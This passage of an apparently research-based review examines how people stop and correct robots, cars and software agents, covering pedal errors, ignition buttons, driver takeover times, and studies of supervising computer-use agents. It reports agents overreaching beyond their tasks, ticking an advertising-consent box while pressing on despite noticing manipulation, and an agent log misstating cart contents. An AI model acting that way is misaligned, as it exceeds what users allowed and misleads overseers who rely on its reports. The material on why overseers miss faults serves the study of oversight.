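Novices also seem not to have realized how little they helped. They rated their confidence at an average of 7.0 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for the experts and 4.2 for the middle group, although only 19 of the 27 people gave ratings. The comparison with experts is based on five people, and the analysis treats each person's four tunnels as independent, so the differences are less certain than the significance tests suggest. Still, this is the clearest evidence that timing well and redirecting well are separate skills.

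The content of a correction matters even more if the robot learns from it. Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, had 14 non-experts correct a robot arm as it scooped almonds into a bag or put a can in a cupboard. The participants used a puck that they pushed and twisted, and practiced the task six times before making 20 attempts. With one method, they took over the arm completely. With the other, the program blended their command with the robot's own:

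movement = (1 − α) × person's command + α × robot's command.

The program lowered α when the person pushed harder, when the two commands disagreed, or when the robot was in an unfamiliar situation. During participants' corrections, α averaged 0.57, so the robot contributed slightly more than half.

Training on the non-experts' takeovers lowered the robot's success rate at scooping almonds to 0%, while training on their blended corrections improved it. Training on corrections from two of the researchers raised it more, to 15% after takeovers and 50% after blended corrections. But the researchers had more rounds of training and used a different controller, so expertise may not explain the whole gap.

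Practice seems to help somewhat. In the experiment with the colored shapes, people missed more faults in the first half than in the second. The 12 computer science and engineering students in *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025), half of them experts, spent less time practicing before they felt ready to guide an arm by hand than before they felt ready to operate it from a distance.

Studies over longer periods are harder to interpret. *I3L* (2026) followed three operators with different levels of experience over three rounds of 25 attempts each. The share of time they spent correcting the robot fell for all three, with the largest drop from 34.6% to 19.9%. But the robot was also learning, so it may just have needed less correction.

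### Taking back what a robot did

None of these experiments tested whether people can get a robot to undo its work. The closest test was of the "backward" command in OpenZilo, which succeeded in 90% of trials by voice and 86% by gesture, almost as often as "forward". But the command only moved the robot backward relative to where it was facing. Suppose a robot drives 2 m forward, turns left and drives 1 m. If its user then sends it 3 m backward, it passes the corner where it turned and ends up about 2.8 m from where it started. To return it to the start, the user has to remember the route and reverse the turn as well.

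LILAC has a button for dropping the latest correction, but this only changes the controls back. If the user has tilted the robot's hand, it stays tilted. The system also can't interpret "undo that" or "no, the other way", because it processes each phrase without using what the user said before. Even a robot that could retrace its movements might not undo their effects. If an arm has put a jar in the wrong box and let go, moving the empty hand back along its path leaves the jar where it is.

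Another approach is to let the person report the fault and have the robot choose the remedy. In *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025) tested such a system with 28 people. The participants had done one practice task, and most had little experience with robots. In one task, the robot put a jar of nuts in a box for office supplies. Participants could report the mistake in their own words, and the robot then apologized and acted to correct it.

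For half the participants, the program also watched for changes in their faces and for remarks that might be reactions to a mistake. If it detected either, it paused the robot and asked a question such as "Is everything going according to plan?" This version detected mistakes faster than the one that relied on explicit reports alone. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2022), people's expressions changed about half a second after a robot dropped a box, though two of the 23 people showed no visible reaction.

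These users had to communicate very little because the researchers had programmed the recoveries in advance. If a robot makes a mistake that its designers didn't foresee, someone still has to tell it what to put back and where.

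## Stopping under time pressure and surprise

Driving is a good case for studying how people fail with a stop command they know well. Most drivers have pressed the brake many thousands of times, yet some still press the accelerator by mistake and hold it down until they crash. Researchers have also timed thousands of drivers taking back control from automated cars, so there is far more data on driving than on robots.

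### Pressing the wrong pedal

In the 1980s, American drivers of almost every brand of car reported the same kind of accident. They said they had started the engine and put a foot on the brake, but when they shifted out of park, the car accelerated at full throttle and the brakes seemed to fail. Government agencies, car makers and private firms searched for a defect that could cause this and never found one.

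In 1989 the psychologist Richard Schmidt argued that these drivers had a foot on the accelerator. Schmidt and Young (2010) explain in *Cars gone wild* how the mistake could last until the crash. The driver means to brake but hits the wrong pedal. When the car moves, the driver presses harder, believing the pedal is the brake. The car goes faster, so the driver presses harder still. A panicking driver has only a few seconds to work out what is wrong.

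Schmidt thought these drivers had correctly decided to brake but missed the brake pedal. Drivers are unlikely to notice this error because they remember deciding to brake. Pressing harder would be the right correction if their foot were on the brake.

Schmidt and Young searched more than a million North Carolina accident reports from 1979 to 1995 and found 3,740 crashes caused by a pedal error. Over 92% happened during ordinary driving rather than parking. In about three quarters of the crashes, the driver's foot slipped off the brake, and in the rest it went straight to the wrong pedal. The researchers classed 84% of the crashes as unhurried, 8% as hurried and 8% as distracted.

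These percentages don't show that hurry is harmless. Drivers aren't in a hurry most of the time, so hurry could make pedal errors much more likely and still account for few of them. Police officers may also have left hurry out of their reports.

A separate search found 39 accidents of the type reported in the 1980s. None of those drivers blamed themselves, and 24 said the accelerator or throttle had malfunctioned. Schmidt and Young suggest that pedal errors may explain essentially all such reports, including a new wave in 2009 and 2010. But they selected the 3,740 crashes because pedal errors had caused them, so their data show that people make this mistake, not what share of unexplained accelerations it causes.

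Car makers fitted a lock that keeps the car in park until the driver presses the brake. A driver who presses the accelerator instead can't shift into gear, even if they don't notice the error. According to a 1994 study that Schmidt and Young cite, the lock cut start-up accidents by about 60%. This drop is also good evidence for Schmidt's explanation, since the lock wouldn't help if the car accelerated by itself while the driver was braking. But the lock can't prevent a pedal error once the car is in gear, when nearly all the errors in North Carolina occurred.

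### A stop button that works differently in an emergency

A driver whose car is running away can also switch off the engine. On some cars with push-button ignition, a short press did this when the car was parked, but the driver had to hold the button for up to three seconds when the car was moving. The designers wanted to prevent accidental shutoffs on the road. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Theft Protection and Rollaway Prevention* (2011), a proposal by the US road safety agency, describes two fatal crashes involving such cars.

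In 2007 a driver in California pressed the button several times as the car accelerated out of control, not knowing it had to be held for three seconds. The car hit another, killing the other driver. In 2009 four people died near San Diego when a borrowed car failed to stop at the end of a highway, apparently because a floor mat had trapped the accelerator. The driver had served in the California Highway Patrol for 19 years, so lack of driving skill is an unlikely explanation. The investigator listed the delayed shut-off among the significant factors and noted that nothing on the dashboard explained it. The 2007 crash is the clearer example of a failed stop command, because that driver described pressing the button.

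NASA engineers who examined such incidents pointed out that people in an emergency go back to the procedure that has always worked. For these drivers, that was a short press of the button, which failed no matter how often they repeated it. Drivers had learned the wrong emergency response from ordinary use, so someone who had used the button daily for years might do worse than someone who had just read the manual.

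In January 2011, the engineering society SAE recommended that a moving car's engine stop after the driver presses the ignition button for between half a second and two seconds, or two or three times in a row. NHTSA proposed a single rule for moving and parked cars. The driver would have to press the button for at least half a second, and the engine would have to stop within one second of the start of the press. At 120 km per hour, a car travels about 33 m in one second and 100 m in three.

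The agency left out repeated presses because it expected the first press to work if drivers always stopped the engine in the same way. This may be too optimistic, because a panicking driver may press the button more briefly than usual, and the proposal would still allow a tap to start the engine. Accepting repeated taps as well would let drivers who make this likely mistake still stop the engine, much as Good and colleagues made their email program accept the words that beginners typed.

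When the driver presses the button in a moving car, some manufacturers' systems shift into neutral instead of stopping the engine, which keeps the power steering and power brakes working. NHTSA opposed this because drivers expect the engine to stop and could be confused into doing something else if it keeps running. The agency also proposed that the engine should stay off unless the driver restarts it.

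These proposals rest mainly on complaints, crash investigations and expert experience. Some members of the SAE committee knew of manufacturers' private studies, but they didn't share the data with the group. Complaints can show that some drivers fail to switch off a moving car, but not how many would. Researchers could measure this by simulating a stuck accelerator, telling drivers nothing about the button, and counting how many discover they have to hold it.

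Some of the complaints may also come from drivers who were pressing the wrong pedal. A button that worked as expected would help them too, because they could use it without knowing why the car was accelerating. NHTSA (2012) proposed a brake-throttle override, which lets the brake pedal cut engine power even if the accelerator is stuck. The override extends a command that drivers already use, but it can't help a driver who never presses the brake.

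### How long drivers take to take over

Some cars drive themselves under certain conditions and warn the driver when the driver needs to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in driving simulators. Take-over time was the time from the warning, or from the danger itself if there was no warning, to the driver's first response. The average across 520 sets of conditions was 2.72 seconds, and the averages for individual sets ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

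The following differences come from experiments that compared two conditions directly:

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget instead of a shorter one | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Doing a visual task without holding anything | 0.29 seconds slower |
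| A warning instead of none | 0.58 seconds faster |
| A sound or vibration instead of a purely visual warning | 1.41 seconds faster |
| The second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |

The results for closed eyes and for sound or vibration come from five or fewer studies each, so they are less certain than the others.

The large effect of a handheld device suggests that much of the delay is physical. In another experiment, Zhang and others found that moving the arms back to the controls took longer than noticing and understanding the warning. Beauchamp's participants also stopped a robot later when they had a demanding second task, but a driver holding a phone has the added delay of putting it down.

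Practice helped a lot, given that drivers had practiced only one takeover. Part of the gain may come from learning what to do, and part from being less surprised. Drivers who could anticipate the warning were about half a second faster, though this too comes from only a few studies. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in more than one condition, so many of the recorded times came from drivers who had already taken over at least once. A driver who hasn't had to take over for months will probably be slower.

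The averages also leave out drivers who never responded. Accidents depend on these drivers and on the slowest of those who did respond, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge when they warn against using their results to set a safe time budget.

### Fast responses and good ones

Drivers with a longer time budget take longer to respond, but this doesn't mean that they do worse. They may check the mirrors or adjust their position before taking the wheel. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, use the term takeover buffer for the time that remains after the driver responds:

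takeover buffer = time budget − takeover time.

The next table applies this to average takeover times at 60 km per hour from a 2024 experiment by Wu and colleagues, which the review includes.

| Time budget | Average takeover time | Buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 2.07 seconds | 0.93 seconds |
| 7 seconds | 2.98 seconds | 4.02 seconds |
| 11 seconds | 3.47 seconds | 7.53 seconds |
| 15 seconds | 3.08 seconds | 11.92 seconds |

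Drivers with three seconds to take over responded fastest, but they had less than a second left to avoid the danger, during which the car would travel about 16 m. Takeover time doesn't include avoiding the danger because it ends when the driver begins to act. Researchers commonly define that moment as a 2-degree turn of the steering wheel or a 10% press of the brake, neither of which shows whether the driver is steering the right way.

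Some of the fastest responses are dangerous in themselves. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which drivers with little time or a heavy mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered too hard. They recommend giving drivers enough time instead of trying to make them respond faster.

In the experiments that Liang and colleagues list, the recommended warning time before a driver takes over ranges from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because the experiments used different measures of a good takeover. One used the feelings of elderly drivers, who preferred 45 seconds to 15. But beyond a certain point, extra time does little for safety, and drivers may mistake a very early warning for a false alarm and ignore it.

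A time budget based on the average driver will also be too short for many people. In one study in the review, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times followed a log-normal curve (a common shape for data with a tail of slow responses), about 8% of them would need more than 7 seconds, the budget used in many experiments. The situation wasn't urgent, though, so some of them may have been slow because they didn't need to hurry.

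Takeover times in real cars can be much shorter. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. The drivers were presumably test drivers whose job was to watch the road. If so, the average is weak evidence of how quickly ordinary owners take over, because they use the automation so that they can do something else.

### Long watches and sudden alarms

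Takeover experiments reveal less about long, uneventful journeys. Zhang and colleagues had to leave drowsiness and the length of the automated drive out of their analysis because many studies didn't record them. Both probably matter, since people who watch for rare events tend to miss more of them as time goes on, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In a 1940s experiment, Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of them after the first half hour.

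Signal detection theory suggests two ways this could happen. Take an overseer who starts with a sensitivity of 2 and a criterion of 1:

| What changes during the watch | Faults caught | Sound actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84% | 16% |
| Sensitivity falls to 1.5 | 69% | 16% |
| Criterion rises to 1.5 | 69% | 7% |

A tired overseer and one who has come to expect that nothing will go wrong both miss about twice as many faults, so a manager who counts only misses can't tell them apart. Rest might help the tired overseer, while the other may need reminders that faults do occur, or practice faults mixed into the real work.

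A sudden, loud alarm can also trigger the startle response, in which people involuntarily blink and tense their muscles. For a moment afterwards, they may find it harder to think through an unfamiliar procedure. The three-position switch for industrial robots makes use of this reflex by stopping the robot when the operator's hand clenches.

Any unexpected event can surprise a person, even without a loud noise. For example, a car might keep accelerating after the driver lets go of the pedal. A startled or surprised person is likely to fall back on habit, which helps if the habitual action is also the right one. An alarm loud enough to rouse a bored overseer should therefore require a simple, familiar action, such as pressing the button they always press.

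### Judging an AI's advice in a hurry

Experiments with AI advice come closer than car takeovers to the decision that someone supervising a software agent has to make, because taking over a car involves movement as well as judgment. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) had people choose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by applying a set of written rules. An AI gave recommendations with explanations, some of which were wrong. The researchers designed the puzzles for people without special knowledge, and a careful person could work out the answer to each one.

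In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, with or without timers urging them to hurry. Some saw the AI's advice before deciding, others saw it only after making an initial choice, and the rest got no help or a mixture. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first were quicker than the other groups but also followed wrong advice more often. Without time pressure, the researchers found no such difference.

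Swaroop and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, a tendency to start from the first answer one sees and adjust it. People in a hurry stop adjusting sooner. In an earlier experiment with 159 people, timers appeared or disappeared every five minutes. Once participants had worked under time pressure, they behaved much the same after the timers disappeared. An overseer who has hurried through a batch of urgent approvals may therefore keep hurrying when there is plenty of time.

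People also differed consistently in how much they relied on the AI. Those who followed wrong advice more often in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half too. Personality test scores were only weakly related to this tendency, so an employer would learn more from watching someone work through a short trial than from a questionnaire.

*Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020) tested people on screening X-ray images of luggage, a task in which a miss is easy to define. Participants had as little as 4.5 seconds per image. Some worked alone, and others had automated advice of high or low reliability. Time pressure made their decisions worse, and advice reduced this effect only if it came after the person's own assessment. People working with the automation mostly did worse than the automation would have done alone.

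That last result shows that adding a hurried person to a reliable system can add more errors than it removes. It doesn't mean that people should stay out of the way when an agent is working. In luggage screening, the person checks the scanner's advice against the same image the scanner used, whereas an agent's user may have information that the agent lacks, such as which client objected to a draft last week.

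In an experiment by Cao and others, which Swaroop and colleagues cite, time pressure increased people's reliance on advice in some cases and reduced it in others, depending on the task and on when the pressure began. The advice arrived after people had made an initial decision. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found that raising the stakes could make people's use of advice either more or less appropriate.

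Whether pressure leads to more misses or more false alarms therefore depends on what the overseer relies on. Suppose an overseer with plenty of time has a sensitivity of 2 and a criterion of 1, and so misses 16% of faults and stops 16% of sound actions. If hurry reduces the sensitivity to 1.4 and the criterion moves to 0.7, halfway between the averages for sound and faulty actions, both error rates rise to 24%. But an agent that goes ahead with an action is in effect recommending it. If the overseer gives that recommendation more weight and the criterion rises to 1.2 instead, misses reach 42% and false alarms fall to about 12%.

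The pattern could reverse if a separate program watched the agent and raised alarms, because a hurried overseer who trusted the alarms too much would stop more sound actions. So hurry by itself should increase both kinds of error, and overreliance on the agent should then lead to fewer needless stops but more missed errors. This is an inference from the experiments and the theory, since choosing an alien's medicine is not the same as interrupting an agent at work.

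### From the driver's seat to the desktop

The takeover times themselves don't apply to software agents. A driver who looks up can usually see the danger and already knows how to brake. A user who returns to an agent may find a 100-word message, which takes about 25 seconds to read at an ordinary pace, roughly nine times the average takeover time. The message may contain nothing about the fault. If the agent is deleting files in a folder that isn't open, the user may see no sign of trouble until the files are gone.

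The warnings in most driving experiments also depend on the car detecting that it needs help. An agent that has misunderstood its instructions may not detect the error, and so may give no warning. Its user then has to notice the fault unaided, so a good warning would probably help more here than the half second it saves a driver suggests.

The findings about habit should carry over better to AI agents, because they don't depend on seeing a road or moving a foot. If one click on a stop button halts an agent's written reply but ending a background job requires opening a menu, each ordinary click trains users to do something that won't end that job in an emergency. Short presses trained drivers in the same way. One click should halt everything, and repeated clicks should never restart the agent.

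If a chat window holds new messages until the agent finishes its current action, a user who types "stop" and sees the agent carry on will probably type it again in capitals, much as a driver who has mistaken the accelerator for the brake presses harder. The window should show immediately whether the agent has received the command and whether it has halted, and it should have a stop button that bypasses the queue.

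Unlike a car on a motorway, a software agent can often wait for its user before it acts, as in the earlier example of the 10-second delay. Designers can also ask for the user's judgment before showing the agent's proposal. In the luggage experiments, that order helped people under time pressure. It would take more of the user's time, so it makes most sense for the few irreversible actions.

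## Experiments on supervising software agents when errors are ambiguous

Someone who sees a software agent tick a box or report a total may not know whether that was a mistake. In several recent studies, people supervised agents that made errors of this kind, and they usually had some way to step in. Many participants were programmers or worked for technology companies, so they probably knew more about software than most users.

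### Meeting fewer faults or correcting more of them

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four oversight strategies with 48 participants in a live web environment. The strategies differed in how they divided work between the person and the agent and in how closely they involved the person. The choice of strategy affected how often people encountered problematic actions more reliably than it affected whether they could correct the ones they saw. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but people's success at intervening did not improve as much.

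Preventing problematic actions can greatly reduce the number left uncorrected, even if users get no better at correcting them. Suppose an agent takes 40 problematic actions in 100 tasks and its users correct half of them, leaving 20. If a plan cuts the 40 to 20 and users still correct half, 10 are left. Without the plan, users would have to correct 75% of the problematic actions to get the same result.

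But these users would be no better prepared if the agent left the plan. In their paper on *Plover*, a system for steering agents through their plans, Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues (2026) list changing layouts and unexpected dialogs among the things that can make an agent drift from what its user wanted. Users may not be watching for this. Mitchell and colleagues report that developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, citing Dhanorkar and Passi's interviews with 17 experienced developers (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026).

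The comparison may also understate how much a plan helps people step in. Agreeing on a plan probably removes the obvious faults first. If the remaining faults are harder to recognize, people who correct the same share of them as before have become better overseers.

Chen and colleagues' qualitative findings suggest that people needed the right controls and also had to recognize, while the agent was still working, that a risky moment called for their judgment.

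### Why a fault can look like good work

Users don't always know exactly what they want until they see a result. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave twelve employees of a large technology firm tasks to complete with an AI agent. The participants were familiar with agents but new to this one. They could edit its plan, take over its browser and approve irreversible actions. One task was to list all the appetizers with tuna on a recipe website. One participant noticed an error in the list and decided it was acceptable. Three others got a list the researchers hadn't expected, but by a reasonable route. Participants often changed their idea of a correct answer as the agent worked, so a researcher who counts missed errors has to decide whether to use the participant's idea of a correct answer or their own.

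A wrong result can also look as plausible as a right one. Another task was to work out how much money a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, where a wrong amount doesn't look odd. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. By comparison, only one of nine attempts to add a pizza to a shopping cart failed. These are failure rates for person and agent together, so the pizza task may simply have been easier for the agent. In the one failure, the participant had added two side dishes to the order. The participant believed the agent's log, which showed three items in the cart when there were only two, so reading the log more carefully would not have helped.

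Other actions are harmful only in context. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that was asked to subscribe to a content creator and ticked a box agreeing to personalized advertising because it treated the agreement as necessary. Ticking a box is a normal part of signing up, and some users wouldn't mind the advertising. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly described agents that did more than they were asked while staying inside the allowed workspace, a fault that a list of forbidden folders can't catch.

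### Watching an agent on a manipulative website

The advertising box is an example of a dark pattern, a design that manipulates people into choices they might not otherwise make. Tang and colleagues tested 16 types, including pre-selected settings and misleading buttons. They first tested six agents, which often failed to recognize the manipulation. Even when an agent mentioned the manipulation in its written reasoning, it tended to prioritize finishing the task. The agents used models from 2025 or earlier, so current agents may do better.

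The researchers then compared people working alone, the best of the six agents working alone, and that agent with a person watching. The person could override the agent at any time and then let it resume. Oversight helped the agent avoid more of the manipulative designs, but the pairs still fell for some of them.

Tang and colleagues found that watching the agent narrowed people's attention and added to their mental workload. Someone who follows the agent's clicks may overlook a small opt-out link that they would have found on their own. Supervision therefore helps less than a simple calculation would predict. If the agent falls for half of the designs, a person working alone falls for 40%, and their failures are independent, only 20% should get past both. But a person whose attention is narrowed by watching the agent misses more than 40%, and is likely to miss the same ones as the agent.

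The people working alone had their own weakness, complying out of habit. An overseer who always accepts the default settings may not see it as a fault when the agent does the same.

Stopping can be the right response to a manipulative website. Tang and colleagues told agents they could end a task if they got stuck, because leaving such a site is one way to avoid being manipulated. A user who only feels uneasy about a checkout page could also end the task with a stop button.

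### Defects that pass the checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded the steps people took to check an agent's work, so their results show where the checking failed. The 36 participants, aged 19 to 35, all knew at least basic Python programming. In each task, an agent wrote one function. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and run preset checks. The code had to pass these checks before participants could hand it over, but the researchers had told them the checks covered only basic functionality.

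Each person did three tasks, saw the results, and then did three more. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task and failed the preset checks in another, where a comment revealed the problem. In the remaining task, the code had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the checks.

In one of the silent-defect tasks, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Running the example supplied with the task wouldn't necessarily reveal this, and neither would a test with a canceled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero.

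The table shows how many people reached each step in the silent-defect tasks.

| Step | First round (36 tasks) | Second round (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Did some checking of their own | 33 | 32 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognized the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it | 9 | 17 |

One more person in each round fixed the defect in another way, so the totals were 10 of 36 (27.8%) and 18 of 35 (51.4%).

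Nearly everyone checked something, but many only reran an example or asked the agent to check its own code. Across both rounds, people fixed 39% of the defects overall and 65% when they made a relevant check. The overall rate probably wouldn't have reached 65% even if everyone had made a relevant check, since the people who knew what to check may also have been better at interpreting what they found.

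Five people had evidence of the defect on their screens but didn't recognize it. Noticing was a single step in the earlier five-step model from fault to effect, but here it involved choosing a useful test and understanding the result.

Participants did about as much checking in the second round as in the first. After adjusting for differences between tasks, they improved significantly at recognizing and fixing defects, but not at choosing relevant checks. Some of the gain may come from suspicion of the experiment. One participant who had failed a task in the first round thought "there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly. Participants also received a list of the errors they had missed an hour earlier, which ordinary users rarely get.

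### What a visible failure changes

When the checks failed, participants could see the problem in the comment without having to suspect it first, and they couldn't hand over the work until the code passed. Their readiness to deal with these failures therefore shows that people respond to a clear signal, but it is little evidence of what they would do if they could ignore that signal.

Dissanayake and colleagues also expected a visible failure to make people more careful. In preliminary interviews with 12 other AI users, one recalled starting to verify things again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. But in the experiment, people caught 39% of silent defects before seeing a visible failure and 40% after seeing one.

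The timing seemed to matter more. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The difference was statistically significant, even after adjusting for task difficulty (people fixed 75% of the defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest). But the 11 cases came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

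If the effect is real, it is a problem for people who supervise reliable agents, because most of those agents' errors come after a long run of good work. Users could practice catching planted errors, but they would have to practice often if one success is enough to undo the benefit.

It is also unclear whether a visible failure makes people better at seeing defects or just more willing to suspect one. The main results don't include how often participants "corrected" code that was already right, which would help distinguish the two. As in the experiment with the robot's mirror eyes, two of every three tasks contained a fault, so participants had good reason to be suspicious.

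### Programming experience and confidence

More experienced programmers fixed more of the silent defects. The six people who called themselves beginners fixed 16.7% and the 23 intermediate programmers fixed 39.1%, but even the seven advanced ones fixed only 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so regular use of agents may not teach people to supervise them.

None of the participants was a complete non-expert, since even the beginners could write simple scripts. People who can't read code would presumably do worse in most of these tasks. But a bookkeeper might do well in the task with charges and refunds, because the useful test requires knowing what a refund does to a balance. The experiment can't show whether this is true, because it measured participants' knowledge of Python but not of each task's subject.

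People had little sense of when they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 cases where they left a silent defect unfixed, they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Less experienced programmers weren't correspondingly less confident. If an agent asked "Are you sure?" before submitting the work, most of these people would say yes.

People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative. These averaged 4.1 out of 5 when people caught the defect and 3.5 when they missed it. The ratings were useful mainly for comparing tasks done by the same person, because people used the scale differently.

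Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Working slowly may help people find defects, but fixing a defect also takes time. Participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they caught the defect (62%) than when they missed it (43%). A program that used clicks and keystrokes to measure its overseer's attention could therefore rate more attentive people as less attentive.

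### Clearer displays

Agents usually show their work as a trace, a running list of what they did and why. Participants in the pizza and aquarium study found the trace long and repetitive. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore had twelve people judge finished answers with three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's process, citations for its answer, and a list of the task's requirements. People found the most errors with the list of requirements and the fewest with the flowchart. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process had been reasonable.

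That explanation is sensible if the agent carries out each step properly. But a flowchart with the step "look up the ticket prices" looks the same whether the agent found the right price or last year's price.

The researchers then built a new display that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and compared it with the existing one, again with twelve participants. The differences below are in standard deviations (Hedges' g), where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

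| Measure | Effect of the new display |
|---|---|
| Time to find errors | 0.65 lower |
| Accuracy | 0.18 higher |
| Confidence in the agent when an error was missed | 0.85 higher |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that accuracy did not meaningfully improve. The study had so few participants that the display could still have a moderate effect on accuracy in either direction. The increase in confidence is a problem even if accuracy stays the same, because people are less likely to recheck a wrong answer when they are confident in it.

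A different display did raise accuracy in *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026). Eight people answered questions about recordings of agents at work. With the new display, they got 93% right instead of 80% and took 90 seconds per question instead of 145. But the questions were factual, such as how the agent had spent its time, and participants were told where to look. A clearer layout should help people find facts, but it may not help much when someone has all the facts and has to judge whether the agent did what they wanted.

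Both studies tested reading after the agent had finished, so the times don't include deciding to stop it or giving a command. Even if a user took only 90 seconds to understand one thing about a running agent, the agent in the earlier example would delete 450 emails in that time.

### Approval requests

An agent can also ask for approval before it acts, which gives the user time and draws attention to a particular action. But too many requests lead to approval fatigue, in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports on 16 people who used agents, more than half of them daily. Only three said they read approval requests carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" button just to dismiss them.

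The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* also became less careful over time and sometimes skipped the review under pressure. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect tiredness or a deadline instead of growing trust, and an agent that inferred its user's preferences from that record would get them wrong.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 34 people who received ordinary approval requests each saw seven actions that went beyond what the task called for. They approved 96 of the 238 actions, or 40.3%. If each decision were independent, someone who faced all seven would have a 97% chance of approving at least one. The actual share of people who approve at least one would be lower if some people refuse nearly everything.

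A person may read a request properly and still approve an agent's extra action because it seems helpful, rather than because they are fatigued. If so, fewer requests wouldn't solve the problem.

Another group in the experiment wrote permission rules in advance, which then settled some of the requests. Among the first 94 participants, this arrangement blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than asking people about each action (95% confidence interval: 10 to 40 points). People have to foresee a fault to write a rule against it, which is hard if the action is harmful only in context. In the full sample, people approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions that the rules left for them to decide. The rules may already have blocked the actions that looked worst, so this rate doesn't show that writing rules made people careless.

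Some requests don't contain enough information for a good decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examines 290 reports about agents and files, found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 31 of these, the request showed a command without explaining its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. In 80 of the reports, the agent had permission to act without asking. Some users accept that risk because the alternative is hundreds of requests per session. (A few reports involved both problems.)

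Asking users about fewer actions can lead them to check more carefully. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, two of which are faulty. If it asks about all 200 and the user reads one request in ten, the user will read an average of 0.2 requests about faulty actions. If it asks about only 20, including one of the faulty ones, and the user reads 80% of the requests, the average rises to 0.8. However, the agent will then take the other faulty action without asking. This approach also depends on a program that can pick out risky actions, and such a program is likely to overlook ambiguous faults.

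Designers can also limit the damage from a careless approval. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system in which clicking "Always Allow" gave permission only within a set boundary, such as one folder, whereas the usual button gave unrestricted use of a tool. People granted these limited permissions 3.5 times as often as they gave lasting permission with the usual requests. The boundary made clicking out of habit less risky, although an agent could still overreach inside the folder.

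### Steering an agent through a long task

Many agents now work for several minutes at a time. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve people at a large technology company who used agents regularly. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch errors, though it felt like a waste of time. One had stopped the agent after seeing it "looking at the wrong folder", which is an easy error to recognize. A participant without a technical background couldn't judge what the agent was doing at all and said, "I basically trust it."

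Eleven of the twelve sometimes switched to other work while they waited, and found it hard to resume where they had left off. Pu and colleagues designed an assistant called Sidecar for these waits. It appears beside the main conversation, lists decisions the agent has made without instructions, and answers questions about the work. It can't act on the work, so users can try out ideas without affecting it. To redirect the agent, they move an idea into the main conversation.

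Sixteen people built a web application or made a video with and without Sidecar. They switched away less and felt more involved in the agent's work when they used it. They also noticed gaps in their own instructions that they would otherwise have found in the finished product. This addresses faults that come from unclear intent. For example, a user who sees that the agent has chosen how to assign dishes for a shared dinner can decide whether they care. But participants also reported a higher mental workload with Sidecar, partly because they had to work out how each suggestion related to what the agent was doing. More involvement may lead people to catch more faults, but measuring that would require an experiment with planted faults.

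How quickly a redirect takes effect can depend on where the user types it. In AgentGUI, a message to the agent interrupts its work and redirects it at once. If the user edits the task description instead, the agent reviews the change only after finishing its current turn. A new user could easily choose the slower method in an emergency, since editing the description is a natural way to change the task.

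AgentGUI can also have a second AI model check the agent's work and send it back with corrections. Zhao and colleagues tested this on a job that required 15 files. After one check, the share of runs that completed the job rose from 44% to 78% for a small model and from 92% to 98% for a larger one. These gains came without any human judgment, but a missing file is a very clear fault. If programs like this catch the clear faults, users will be left with the faults that depend on what they meant.

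## Tests of how agents respond to a stop or a change of instruction

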